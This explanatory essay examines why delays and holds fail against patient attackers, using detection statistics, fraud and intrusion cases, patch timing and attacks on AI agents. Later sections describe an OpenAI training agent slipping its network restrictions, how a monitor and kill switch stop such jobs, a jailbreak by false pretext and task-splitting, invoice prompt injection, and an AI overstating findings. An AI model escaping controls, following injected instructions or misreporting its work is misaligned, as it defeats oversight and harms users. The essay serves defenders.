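A delay fails against a patient attack because the hold expires before anyone has a reason to cancel the held action. For example, an account that a criminal opened years ago passes any rule based only on account age. Patient attackers have four main methods: they keep each action too small to set off an alarm, earn trust before abusing it, plant something that stays inactive for months, or gradually change what the system treats as normal.

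### Staying below the alarm threshold

Many servers block an internet address after a set number of failed logins. Attackers who control many hijacked computers can spread their guesses across them so that no address reaches the limit. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a server that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses. The attempts went through possible usernames in order, starting with "aaa", so somebody was clearly coordinating the computers.

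In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson (2013) looked for such attacks in eight years of login records from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US research centre with about 4,000 staff and visitors. They first excluded every computer that had failed to log in 20 or more times in an hour on a single server, because ordinary tools catch those. The remaining records contained 35 campaigns involving more than 9,000 attacking computers, which on average tried each of the laboratory's machines about twice an hour. The longest campaign lasted about a month and a half. Two campaigns broke in, and the laboratory apparently never noticed one of them.

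In a campaign in autumn 2009, 1,734 computers each made fewer than six login attempts an hour, or about one every 11 minutes. A ten-second delay before each response would hardly have hindered the attackers, because they could have kept to the same schedule.

Each attacking computer looked like a user who had forgotten a password, but together they raised the laboratory's overall failure rate. Javed and Paxson therefore first counted failures in each batch of 100 logins across the whole site, regardless of address. Batches normally averaged 7 failures, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 4.24. They wanted to detect attacks that added ten failures per batch.

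### How long a small change takes to notice

One batch with 17 failures proves little, because chance alone produces one now and then. A method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", adds up the evidence from successive readings:

S_n = max(0, S_(n−1) + Y_n − μ − k).

S starts at zero, Y_n is the latest reading, μ is the normal average, and k is an allowance, usually set to half the change the defender wants to detect. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold H.

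At the laboratory, μ was 7 and k was 5, so each batch added its number of failures minus 12 to S. Normally, S falls by five per batch on average and keeps returning to zero. During an attack of the chosen size, it rises by five per batch and passes a threshold of 20 at about the fifth batch. The laboratory had about five batches a day, so detection took a day, and by then the attackers had made about 50 guesses.

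| Threshold H | Average time between false alarms | Average time until detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 days | 14 hours |
| 20 | 2 years | 24 hours |
| 30 | 55 years | 34 hours |
| 40 | 1,450 years | 43 hours |

Waiting about ten hours longer makes false alarms about 26 times rarer. Javed and Paxson chose a threshold of 20, which by their table should give one false alarm every two years, or about four in eight years, although they wrote that it would give two a year. When they ran the detector on eight years of records with suspected attackers removed, it raised 12 false alarms. Real users' mistakes are probably more clustered than the model assumes, but 12 in eight years is still very few.

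The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let δ be the size of the change in standard deviations, and γ the average number of readings between false alarms. If readings follow a bell curve, a reading x standard deviations above normal provides evidence of δx − δ²/2 that an attack is under way. This averages −δ²/2 in normal times and +δ²/2 during an attack. Chance lifts the sum to a height h roughly once in e^h readings, so the threshold has to be about ln γ. Climbing that far in steps of δ²/2 takes about

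N = 2 ln γ / δ²

readings. The damage by then is δ × N, or 2 ln γ / δ, so a weaker attack does more damage in total before detection.

Suppose a company checks its losses daily, they normally vary by $1,000, and γ is 1 million.

| Size of the change, δ | Stolen per day | Days until detection | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,000 | 7 | $14,000 |
| 1 | $1,000 | 28 | $28,000 |
| 0.5 | $500 | 111 | $55,000 |
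| 0.1 | $100 | 2,763 | $276,000 |

By this formula, a thief who takes a tenth as much per day steals ten times as much in total, though it takes more than seven years. But the formula overestimates the wait for weak attacks. A closer approximation gives 24 days for δ = 1 and about 1,500 days for δ = 0.1, so the total stolen grows sixfold rather than tenfold.

A three-day hold on every payment would not change N, which depends only on δ and γ. If the company examines payments as they arrive, it can cancel those still on hold when the alarm sounds, which prevents three days' worth of theft. That is $3,000 of the $28,000 when δ is 1, but only $300 of the $276,000 when δ is 0.1.

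Tolerating more false alarms helps much more. A million days between false alarms is far too cautious. With one every 1,000 days, detecting the weakest attack in the table takes about 240 days instead of 1,500, by the closer approximation, and the thief gets $24,000. Reducing the normal variation also helps, for example by comparing Mondays only with other Mondays. If the company halves the variation, δ doubles, and by the formula both the wait and the loss fall by three quarters.

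Defenders have to choose k with weak attacks in mind. With k at 5, an attack that adds fewer than five failures per batch leaves the sum falling on average, so it may never cause an alarm. A second CUSUM with a smaller k would detect weaker attacks, but it would take longer.

### Earning trust first

CUSUM can only detect a change, and an attacker who is building trust may do nothing wrong for years. A fraudster can open a credit account in an invented name, repay small loans on time, then borrow as much as possible and disappear. The early repayments are genuine, so they don't reveal the fraud. Holding the last loan for three days would give the lender no new information unless it used the time to check that the borrower exists.

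Slowing the growth of trust can work better than holding the final transaction. Suppose the fraudster pays $20 a month in interest and the credit limit rises by $100 a month. After two years the account has cost $480 and can yield $2,400, a profit of $1,920. If the limit rises by only $50 a month, the profit falls to $720. The fraudster can wait longer, but earns $30 for each month of pretence instead of $80. To make the fraud unprofitable, the limit could rise by no more than $20 a month, which would make the account nearly useless to honest borrowers.

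Attackers can even earn money while they wait. North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and draw a salary while they gain access to internal systems. Kutscher reports that in cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time to detection was 122 days. A three-month probation period would have ended about a month earlier. Jia Tan did useful work on xz for more than two years before releasing the backdoor.

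A longer record of good work is therefore weak evidence that someone is not a determined impostor. Employers can check identity separately from performance, and can require a second person to approve the actions that could do the most damage, however long the employee has worked there. Kutscher recommends checking identity repeatedly and giving each person only the access their work requires.

### Lying dormant

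Some intruders install a backdoor and leave it alone until they need it. A hold applies to requests, and an unused backdoor makes none.

The longest stays that Kutscher describes involved BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders installed on network equipment such as the devices that let staff connect to the office from home. It stayed undetected for nearly 400 days. Ordinary security software can't run on this equipment, and the backdoor worked in memory, so it left investigators little to examine. Espionage groups on such devices could copy data and passwords that passed through, but they had no reason to hurry, and holding each of their actions for a day would have hindered them very little.

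Cases like these largely explain why the median dwell time rose to 14 days, according to Mandiant (2026). The intruders often hid on equipment that does not report to normal monitoring systems. The rise does not simply reflect worse detection by companies, since they found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent the year before.

Companies also lose evidence when intruders stay for a long time. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, but espionage intruders stayed for a median of 122 days. In more than half of those cases, a company with 90-day logs would have had no record of the original break-in. An intruder who stayed for 400 days would have broken in 310 days before the oldest surviving log entry.

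### Changing what counts as normal

Many detectors regularly relearn what normal activity looks like, because legitimate activity changes over time. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when traffic is more than 10 per cent above last week's. An attacker who increases traffic by 9 per cent a week never sets off the alarm, but traffic doubles in about two months and reaches nine times its original level in six months.

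*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested this kind of attack on a more sophisticated detector. The detector learned the usual pattern of traffic across a large network and flagged anything that didn't fit, such as a sudden flood of messages meant to overwhelm a victim. Each week it relearned the pattern from the previous week's data, leaving out anything it had flagged. Anything it had missed stayed in the data and affected what it learned to treat as normal.

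Before any manipulation, the detector missed 3.67 per cent of floods. The researchers then simulated an attacker who gradually added traffic along the route of a planned flood. When traffic grew by 5 per cent a week, the detector missed 50 per cent of floods after three weeks, and when it grew by 15 per cent a week, the detector missed more than 70 per cent. At the slower growth rates, the detector rejected only about 5 per cent of the added traffic each week. At 15 per cent, it rejected much more at first, but after a month it had learned to accept most of the added traffic.

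These results come from artificial traffic that was unusually steady from week to week. The researchers had six months of real data, but it varied too much for the detector to work consistently even without an attacker. The steadier traffic should have made detection easier, so the detector's failure still matters, but the exact percentages may not apply to real networks.

Holding the extra traffic for an hour or a day would not have helped, because the detector would have received the same gradual increase later and learned the same thing from it.

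Other detectors are harder to mislead. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied neural networks that detect attacks on industrial machinery, and could not train them to accept larger attacks without triggering an alert in the process. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* shows mathematically that an unrestricted attacker can mislead a simple detector that keeps updating its model of normal traffic, but that the defender can make this as difficult as they like by limiting the attacker's share of the traffic and monitoring the false-alarm rate.

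Rubinstein and colleagues countered the attack by replacing measures that extreme values can distort with more robust ones based on medians. If five readings are 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, both their average and their median are 100. Changing the last to 1,000 raises the average to about 280 but leaves the median at 100. The robust detector was much less affected by the added traffic, and worked about as well as the original when there was no manipulation. But a median protects the detector only while most of the readings are genuine, and an attacker who can shift nearly all of them also shifts the median.

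### What limits an attacker's patience

Even patient attackers can't wait indefinitely, because passwords expire, companies replace machines and a later reward is worth less. The last of these matters least, since at the discount rate Axelrod and Iliev use, a reward is still worth 89 per cent of its original value after 400 days. Losing access is a bigger risk. If a company replaces each machine at random, once a year on average, an intruder has only a 33 per cent chance of still having access after 400 days. Combined with the discount, this reduces the reward's expected value to 30 per cent of the original.

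van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, analysed such resets as a game. An attacker and a defender compete for a resource such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any moment by paying a fixed cost, but neither knows who is in control until they make a move. The defender's move might be to reinstall the server, and the attacker's is to break in again. Each player's score is the share of time they are in control minus the average cost of their moves.

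Suppose the defender reinstalls a server every T days and the attacker doesn't know when the next reset is due. A break-in then gives the attacker T/2 days of control on average. If breaking in costs as much as ten days of control are worth, it is profitable only if T is more than 20. If the defender resets more often than that, the attacker loses on average, and a rational attacker gives up.

Resetting a server regularly is worthwhile only if each reset is a small burden on the defender. If that burden equals the value of one day of control, resetting every 20 days uses up 5 per cent of the server's value. If it equals the value of ten days, resetting uses up half. The researchers therefore recommended making systems easy to rebuild, for example by running servers as virtual machines, which administrators can replace with a clean copy.

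An attacker who learns that resets happen every 20 days can break in right after each one, which gives almost constant control and a net gain worth ten days in every 20. Random resets prevent this. If resets still average one every 20 days but the next is always equally likely to come at any moment, the attacker's best plan is to break in about every 34 days, which gives control 48 per cent of the time and a net gain of less than four days in every 20. In the researchers' experiments, the defender did better still by waiting a fixed time after each reset and then a random time, probably because two resets in quick succession waste the second.

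Delay is more useful when combined with resets. If every action has to wait three days, an intruder who stays for 400 days loses less than 1 per cent of that time. If the defender resets the server every 20 days, an intruder who breaks in at an unknown point in the schedule has ten days on average, and the delay reduces the usable time to 7.2 days. The defender could then reset every 25 days instead of every 20 and still make break-ins unprofitable, provided that each reset also cancels any waiting actions.

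FlipIt assumes that a reset always removes the intruder, but according to Kutscher, BRICKSTORM routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up. The game is also a better model of attackers who benefit from continuous control than of those who need control only once. For example, a thief who has copied a customer database keeps the copy after the defender reinstalls the server.

### What works against slow attacks

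A daily limit resets each day, so a thief who stays below it can keep stealing for years. A cumulative limit adds up losses over a much longer period. If the company in the earlier example required a review whenever unexplained losses on an account reached $5,000, it would catch the $100-a-day thief after 50 days and the $1,000-a-day thief after five. Stealing more slowly would no longer increase the total. The limit works only if honest accounts seldom reach it and the review is good enough to find the theft.

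The same approach works against slow worms that guess addresses. With a worm like Code Red, only about one guess in 12,000 reached a vulnerable machine. If every computer could contact 10,000 new addresses before someone had to check it, an infected machine would infect 0.84 others on average. An outbreak that started on one machine would reach about six in total and then die out, whatever its speed. A worm that tries one new address a second, just slow enough that the virus throttle would not delay it, would use up this allowance in less than three hours. The limit would do little against the contagion worm, which wastes no contacts.

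Short-lived credentials remove access that an intruder has already gained. Kutscher describes thieves who collect long-lived tokens, which let a program into an account without a password, and use them to enter the systems of a software supplier's customers. A thief who steals a token at a random point in its life can use it for half that life on average, which is six months for a one-year token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token.

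A short token lifetime also makes a hold useful again. If a system holds a large transfer for 24 hours and checks the token again before releasing the money, a stolen one-hour token will have expired. This fails if the intruder controls the machine that requests new tokens, because the intruder can keep renewing them.

Defenders can guard against gradual changes to what counts as normal by keeping a fixed baseline alongside the one that updates. In the earlier example, traffic that grows by 9 per cent a week is 19 per cent above its starting level after two weeks, so a detector with the same 10 per cent limit and a fixed baseline would raise an alarm. Legitimate growth will eventually trigger the alarm too, so a person should find out why activity has risen before approving each change to the baseline.

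Some signals are too unstable for a fixed baseline. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tested CUSUM on the prediction errors of AI models that learn how a body moves. The false-alarm rate was above 95 per cent because the errors varied so much on their own. Javed and Paxson had an easier task, since the laboratory's failure rate changed only slowly over the years. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* also found that some disturbances caused a breakdown before any internal monitor could respond, and recommended monitoring from outside by a separate system.

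Later audits can find attacks that produced no alarm at the time. Auditors need logs that go back further than intruders usually stay, and Kutscher advises storing them centrally and keeping them well beyond 90 days. Auditors should also check what is installed and who has access, because a dormant backdoor may not appear in a log of recent activity. If each monthly audit has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a backdoor, the chance that it survives a year is 7 per cent. But a scan that misses a backdoor once may miss it every time, so auditors should vary what they check.

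## When slowing a system down helps the attacker

A delay that fails to stop a patient attacker usually does little harm. It does more harm when the defender has to hurry, such as after a flaw in widely used software becomes public. The software's maker releases a patch, a new version without the flaw, which protects users only once they install it. Users are exposed from the first working exploit (a method of breaking in through the flaw) until they install the patch, so any added delay in that period prolongs their exposure.

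### How soon attackers use a new flaw

*SoK* (2026), a survey of how well AI models find and exploit flaws, measured the time from a flaw's official public record to its entry in a catalogue of exploited flaws. For flaws that entered the catalogue within 90 days, the yearly median stayed between two and five days from 2022 to 2026. *SoK* concludes that the time to attack has not noticeably shortened.

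Other figures suggest a steep fall in the time to exploitation. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) puts the median at about 550 days for flaws published in 2019–2021 and between 3 and 11 days for those published in 2024–2026. Much of that fall is probably an artefact of the data. Nearly all the catalogue records the paper uses also appear in a list that CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, started only in November 2021, so a flaw published in mid-2020 could not have entered that list for 16 months. Recent flaws also have not existed long enough for anyone to have exploited them after a long delay. *SoK* avoids this second problem by using the same 90-day window for every flaw.

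Security vendors also report faster attacks. Rapid7's *threat landscape report 2026* says the median time from a flaw's publication to its addition to CISA's list fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google's researchers measured a mean time to exploitation of 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means attacks began before the patch came out, but a mean of −7 doesn't show that attacks typically begin that early. The mean would also be −7 if attackers exploited four flaws five days after the patch and a fifth 55 days before it.

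All such figures depend on dates that are hard to establish. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected exploitation dates for 3,756 flaws, but 2,401 of these were the day a catalogue listed the flaw, so the attacks must have started earlier. In their first attempt, 40 per cent of the dates were wrong because one data feed had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. When the first evidence of exploitation came after a flaw's disclosure, the median gap was 298 days. The two to five days in *SoK* therefore describe the flaws that attackers adopt quickly, which are the ones that make patching urgent.

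### What each day costs

Suppose a patch is available on the day a flaw becomes public, attackers will exploit the flaw, and they are equally likely to start on any day if they haven't already. If the median time until they start is m days, a team that installs the patch after w days is exposed for an average of

w − (m / ln 2) · (1 − 2^(−w/m)) days.

The table uses both ends of the range in *SoK*.

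| Patch installed after | Attacks already under way (m = 5) | Average exposure (m = 5) | Attacks already under way (m = 2) | Average exposure (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 13% | 0.07 days | 29% | 0.15 days |
| 3 days | 34% | 0.5 days | 65% | 1.1 days |
| 7 days | 62% | 2.5 days | 91% | 4.4 days |
| 14 days | 86% | 7.8 days | 99% | 11.1 days |
| 30 days | 98% | 22.9 days | almost 100% | 27.1 days |

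Later days of waiting add more exposure than earlier ones. With a five-day median, the first week adds 2.5 days of exposure and the second adds 5.3. The pattern is reversed for a cooldown on ordinary releases, which is a good reason for Dependabot to exempt security fixes from its default wait.

Delaying a patch adds little exposure for most flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that, for a group of large US technology firms, attackers exploited about 1.4 per cent of newly disclosed flaws within a month. If that rate applies, spending three days testing a patch for an unremarkable flaw adds about 11 minutes of exposure on average. If attackers are already using the flaw, the same delay adds three days of exposure, almost 400 times as much. A single waiting period for all patches is therefore a poor policy. A team can take its time testing most patches if it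 can quickly identify the few flaws that attackers are using.

### Delays before the patch arrives

Users also have to wait for the software's maker to fix flaws. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to software companies, gives the companies 120 days to fix a flaw. According to *SoK*, the median fix took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter's median was 148 days, though it covers only 28 cases. AI tools now find flaws in bulk, which can create a large backlog. By November 2026, developers had fixed 24 per cent of the 2,118 flaws reported through a project called Patch the Planet.

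Fixing a flaw slowly does no harm while attackers don't know about it, but they may find it too. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is good at finding flaws. Mosk compared those firms with Chinese technology firms that could not use it. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures and took no longer to fix flaws, and the chance that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it became public fell by about 70 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the firms and Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules. It also doesn't show when users installed the fixes.

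Attackers can learn about a flaw from its published fix, so a delay in installing the fix can be dangerous. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google report that attackers are using language models to work backwards from patches to the flaws they repair. Android phones are especially exposed because they run on Linux, whose developers publish fixes openly. *Aftershock* (2026) found that fixes took a median of 21.5 days to reach the monthly versions of Android's core, and 39 per cent were still missing after 30 days. The median for Google's own Pixel phones was 181 days, but that figure comes from only eight cases.

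### The PHP emergency

About 70 per cent of websites run on the programming language PHP. In October 2026, PHP's developers were preparing patches for two critical flaws that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. They had kept the details secret so that everyone would learn of the flaws and get the patches at the same time. This kind of delay helps defenders as long as the details stay secret.

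*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that flaws in PHP leaked one day early, before the scheduled patch. From then on, the wait for the patch helped attackers. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out on 21 October.

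Website owners had few good options before the patch was released. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, collected the advice then in circulation, which included blocking certain file uploads. A PHP developer replied to one such suggestion that only the patch would work. Owners could also take their sites offline, which shut out attackers and everyone else. Tsai quotes the security company Malwarebytes, which reported warnings to consider doing this until owners could patch their sites, and thought this might explain why some sites were in maintenance mode. Going offline in effect put visitors' requests on hold, which was bearable because the patch was due within hours.

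It is unclear how much damage attackers did. *PHP releases emergency fixes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes active exploitation and reports that some of the world's biggest websites said hackers had targeted them, but those sites may not have been breached. Arghire describes attempts and probing, which don't show that anyone got in either. Such early reports would also miss intruders who got in and stayed quiet.

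PHP's developers did not treat every flaw as an emergency. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that another serious flaw, which researchers revealed a few days later, got no emergency patch.

### The outages of November 2026

Emergency patches can also take systems down. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe a series of failures within a week.

| Date | Organisation | What it or officials gave as the cause |
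|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix |
| 13 November | FAA | A network malfunction, which grounded US flights for over four hours |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance, including patches after the PHP alert |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Only the NSA's failure has a clear public link to urgent patching. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did not "come back up" after the PHP patches. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) relays a report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the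 NSA had blamed the wider run of outages on fixes for flaws found by AI.

Microsoft's failure is a poor example of haste, because the company had begun deploying the faulty network fix over the summer and the defect went unnoticed for months. A slow rollout catches a fault only if the fault has visible effects during the rollout. Similarly, a cooldown misses a backdoor that stays dormant throughout it.

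Patching quickly still carries a risk. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports warnings from former security officials that pressure to patch quickly can increase downtime. *'What the hell is going on?'* (Geller, 2026) predicts that businesses will struggle with ageing systems as AI finds more flaws. A company with 1,000 servers can reduce the risk by patching ten first and watching them for two hours. A bad patch then breaks ten servers instead of 1,000, and the other 990 are exposed for two extra hours rather than three extra days. The company also needs a quick way to restore the previous version.

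### Intruders already inside

Speed matters again once an intruder has got into one machine and is trying to reach others. Security companies call the time this takes "breakout time". The AI agent in the Argentine healthcare organisation needed about 17 minutes to get passwords from a central server. That is a better guide to breakout time than the 22-second median from Mandiant, a vendor, which is for hand-offs between criminal groups. But the Argentine case is a single one, and Columbus's account of it also draws on the security industry.

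A defender facing an intruder like that has minutes to cut off the first machine, and waiting for a manager's approval would use up most of them. Darktrace's customer isolated an infected device hours after the alert, which was also too late.

### Why alarms and halts should not wait

In Schwartau's inequality, P > D + R, a hold helps the defender by lengthening the protection time, P. But if the system delays every message equally, it also delays the alarm, which lengthens the detection time, D, and the order to cancel, which lengthens the reaction time, R. A delay of h then adds h to the left side and 2h to the right, so the defender's margin shrinks by h.

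In Schwartau's imaginary office, a ten-minute hold on transfers left 50 seconds to spare. If the alarm and the cancellation each have to wait ten minutes as well, the response takes 29 minutes 10 seconds and finishes more than 19 minutes after the money has gone. Similarly, a hold does little for a customer who spends an hour in a telephone queue trying to cancel a payment.

An incident at OpenAI shows that stopping a system can take hours even when the problem is detected quickly. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent in training that found a gap in its network restrictions on 20 September 2026 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it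 by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, so nearly all of the delay was in R.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now takes place without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. A central system can stop the model output of any frontier research job within 35 seconds of an order.

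According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring model checks what other models are doing and sends the identity number of any suspicious job to the central system. The next time that job requests output from its model, the computers running the model check the job's permission and refuse the request. The 35-second delay occurs because those computers store recent permissions for a short time instead of checking again at every request. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

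A CrowdStrike executive put the rate for AI intruders at 1,500 commands an hour. At that rate, an agent could issue about 15 commands in 35 seconds and 3,750 in two and a half hours. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or the monitoring system triggers an intervention. If staff had ordered a halt as soon as they acknowledged the September alert, the agent would still have been online for more than 15 minutes. Stopping a model's output also may not stop a program the agent has already started elsewhere.

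OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that if the central system fails, model output stops. An attacker therefore can't keep a job running by disabling the system, but anyone who disabled it could halt OpenAI's frontier research. A laboratory can reasonably accept that risk, while a hospital might prefer its computers to keep running if such a system failed.

### What to slow and what to keep fast

A system should therefore slow actions that are hard to undo and keep protective ones fast. Many actions come in pairs, where one reduces what an account or program can do and the other increases it.

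| Keep fast | Slow down |
|---|---|
| Freeze an account | Unfreeze it |
| Lower a transfer limit | Raise it |
| Cancel a held payment | Release it early |
| Revoke an access key | Issue a new one |
| Make a backup | Delete the last one |
| Stop an AI agent | Give it more access |

Exchanges already follow a version of this rule when they let market makers withdraw stale quotes without delay. A patch is harder to classify because it protects against a known flaw but also adds new code. It should therefore go in fast only if the team can verify where it came from and can remove it.

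Attackers can disguise a harmful action as a protective one, as when a caller urges a victim to move savings to a "safe account". A system should therefore classify an action by its effect and ignore the reason given for it. A transfer to a new payee is hard to undo, whatever the customer believes it is for. The same caution applies to a software release described as an urgent security fix.

Some protective actions do harm when an attacker uses them. Korean criminals use account freezes for extortion. An intruder with an administrator's password could revoke every other administrator's access within seconds, order a large transfer, and wait out the hold with nobody left to cancel the transfer. A company can prevent this by making sure no single person can remove everyone who can cancel, and by restarting the hold whenever that group changes.

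Keeping emergency stops short also helps. Suppose a stop costs a business $2,000 an hour and an uninterrupted attack would cost $200,000. One-hour stops that prevent real attacks break even when only one alarm in 100 is real, so staff can act on weak evidence. A week-long stop costs $336,000, which is more than the attack, so a criminal could do more financial damage by triggering a false alarm than by attacking. Stops should therefore end automatically unless someone renews them, and someone has to investigate in the meantime, because otherwise a real attacker can just wait an hour.

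## Which attacks on AI agents are time-sensitive

An AI agent can carry out an attack or be the victim of one. Attackers often take over an agent by prompt injection, which means planting text in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that it follows their instructions instead of its user's. Agents read and act within seconds, so adding a delay seems a natural defence. The table shows what a delay would achieve against six kinds of attack and what it would leave to other defences.

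| Attack | What the attacker needs | What a delay removes | What it leaves | What else is required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated intrusion | To reach the goal before defenders react | Part of the agent's lead over the defenders | The flaws, the stolen passwords and an agent that can wait | Alarms that go off during the delay, and someone able to respond |
| Prompt injection that triggers a payment or data leak | One harmful action | The certainty that the action takes effect at once | The planted text and the full value of the action | A reviewer who knows something the agent doesn't |
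| Prompts that spread between agents | Each copy to reach more than one new agent | Some of the growth per hour | The number of agents eventually affected | Filters or clean-up that stop most copies |
| Planted false memories | A later request related to the memory | Almost nothing | The memory, until someone deletes it | A record of where each memory came from |
| Poisoned training data | A few hundred documents, and later a trigger | Almost nothing | The backdoor | Checks on the data and on the finished model |
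| Long-run persuasion | A person who keeps talking | Perhaps the advantage of instant replies | The arguments and the relationship | Advice from someone outside the conversation |

### Break-ins run by agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a hacking group using its Claude Code agent to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group told Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive testing, and split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

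Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work in the campaign. At its busiest it made thousands of requests, several every second, which no human team could match. Each victim may have received far fewer. If Claude made three requests a second and divided them evenly among 30 targets, each target would have received one every ten seconds, which is normal for a busy server. Only Anthropic could see the total, so a rate limit would probably have worked better there than at the victims. Even then, the attackers could have spread the work over more accounts. Anthropic banned several accounts during the ten days it spent mapping the campaign.

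The group also doesn't seem to have been in much of a hurry, because it built pauses into the attack. Claude typically spent one to four hours finding and testing a way in, then waited 2 to 10 minutes while a person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in. Extracting data took it two to six hours, followed by 5 to 20 minutes of review. Human approval therefore took up roughly 3 to 5 per cent of each stage. Some sessions ran over several days, and Claude kept records so that it could resume work after an interruption. A one-hour hold on a sensitive step would have been little more than a nuisance to these attackers. Anthropic also found signs that they passed lasting access to other teams, which suggests that what they wanted would still be useful later.

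Claude's mistakes may have slowed them down too. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

A laboratory test gives a better idea of how long an unaided break-in takes. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, as described in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for models to find. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

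| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra took almost three times as long as its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but both succeeded every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Skill explains why the models' results differed, and the difference in speed between the two successful models affected only how much the attacks cost. Twelve successes in twelve attempts don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra never fails, but its true success rate on this network is very probably above 78 per cent.

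The test can't show how much speed helps against active defenders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The survival formula used earlier for payments and software gives a rough estimate of how defenders would change the result. The table assumes that they find and stop intruders at a constant rate, with a half-life of either one day or 14 days. The 14-day figure is the median stay that Mandiant reported for 2025.

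| Attack | Chance of success, half-life of 1 day | Chance of success, half-life of 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 15.4 hours | 64% | 97% |
| The same, with a 24-hour hold on one necessary step | 32% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 42.6 hours | 29% | 92% |

The hold halves the attacker's chances if defenders usually take a day to respond, but barely changes them if defenders usually take two weeks. An automated intrusion is therefore time-sensitive only at organisations that already respond quickly.

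Agents may also be better than people at waiting. The costs in the test are for using the model, so an agent that sits idle during a 24-hour hold adds almost nothing to them. A human team expects wages and may get bored or move on to an easier target, as many spammers did when mail servers temporarily rejected their messages. An attacker with an agent can schedule the next step for when the hold expires and attack other networks in the meantime.

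### A second look at the same email

A company might let an agent pay its bills. An attacker emails the agent an invoice with a note saying the supplier has changed its bank account, and the agent sends the money to the new account.

Agents still fall for instructions of this kind. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, adding one malicious instruction to information that the agent looked up during its first task. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna did what the attacker wanted during that same task in 21 to 25 per cent of runs, before the researchers had tuned the instruction's wording.

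The forged invoice is just as valuable to the attacker after a hold, so the hold helps only if the review catches the forgery. If the agent rereads the email an hour later, it will probably reach the same conclusion, because the note in the email hasn't changed. A manager who sees only "Pay supplier £4,000 for invoice 118" might reach it too. A clerk can use information that the attacker couldn't change, by comparing the account number with last year's payments or phoning the supplier on a number from the original contract.

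Let f be the chance that an attack fools the agent, and m the chance that the reviewer then misses it. The attack succeeds with probability

f × m.

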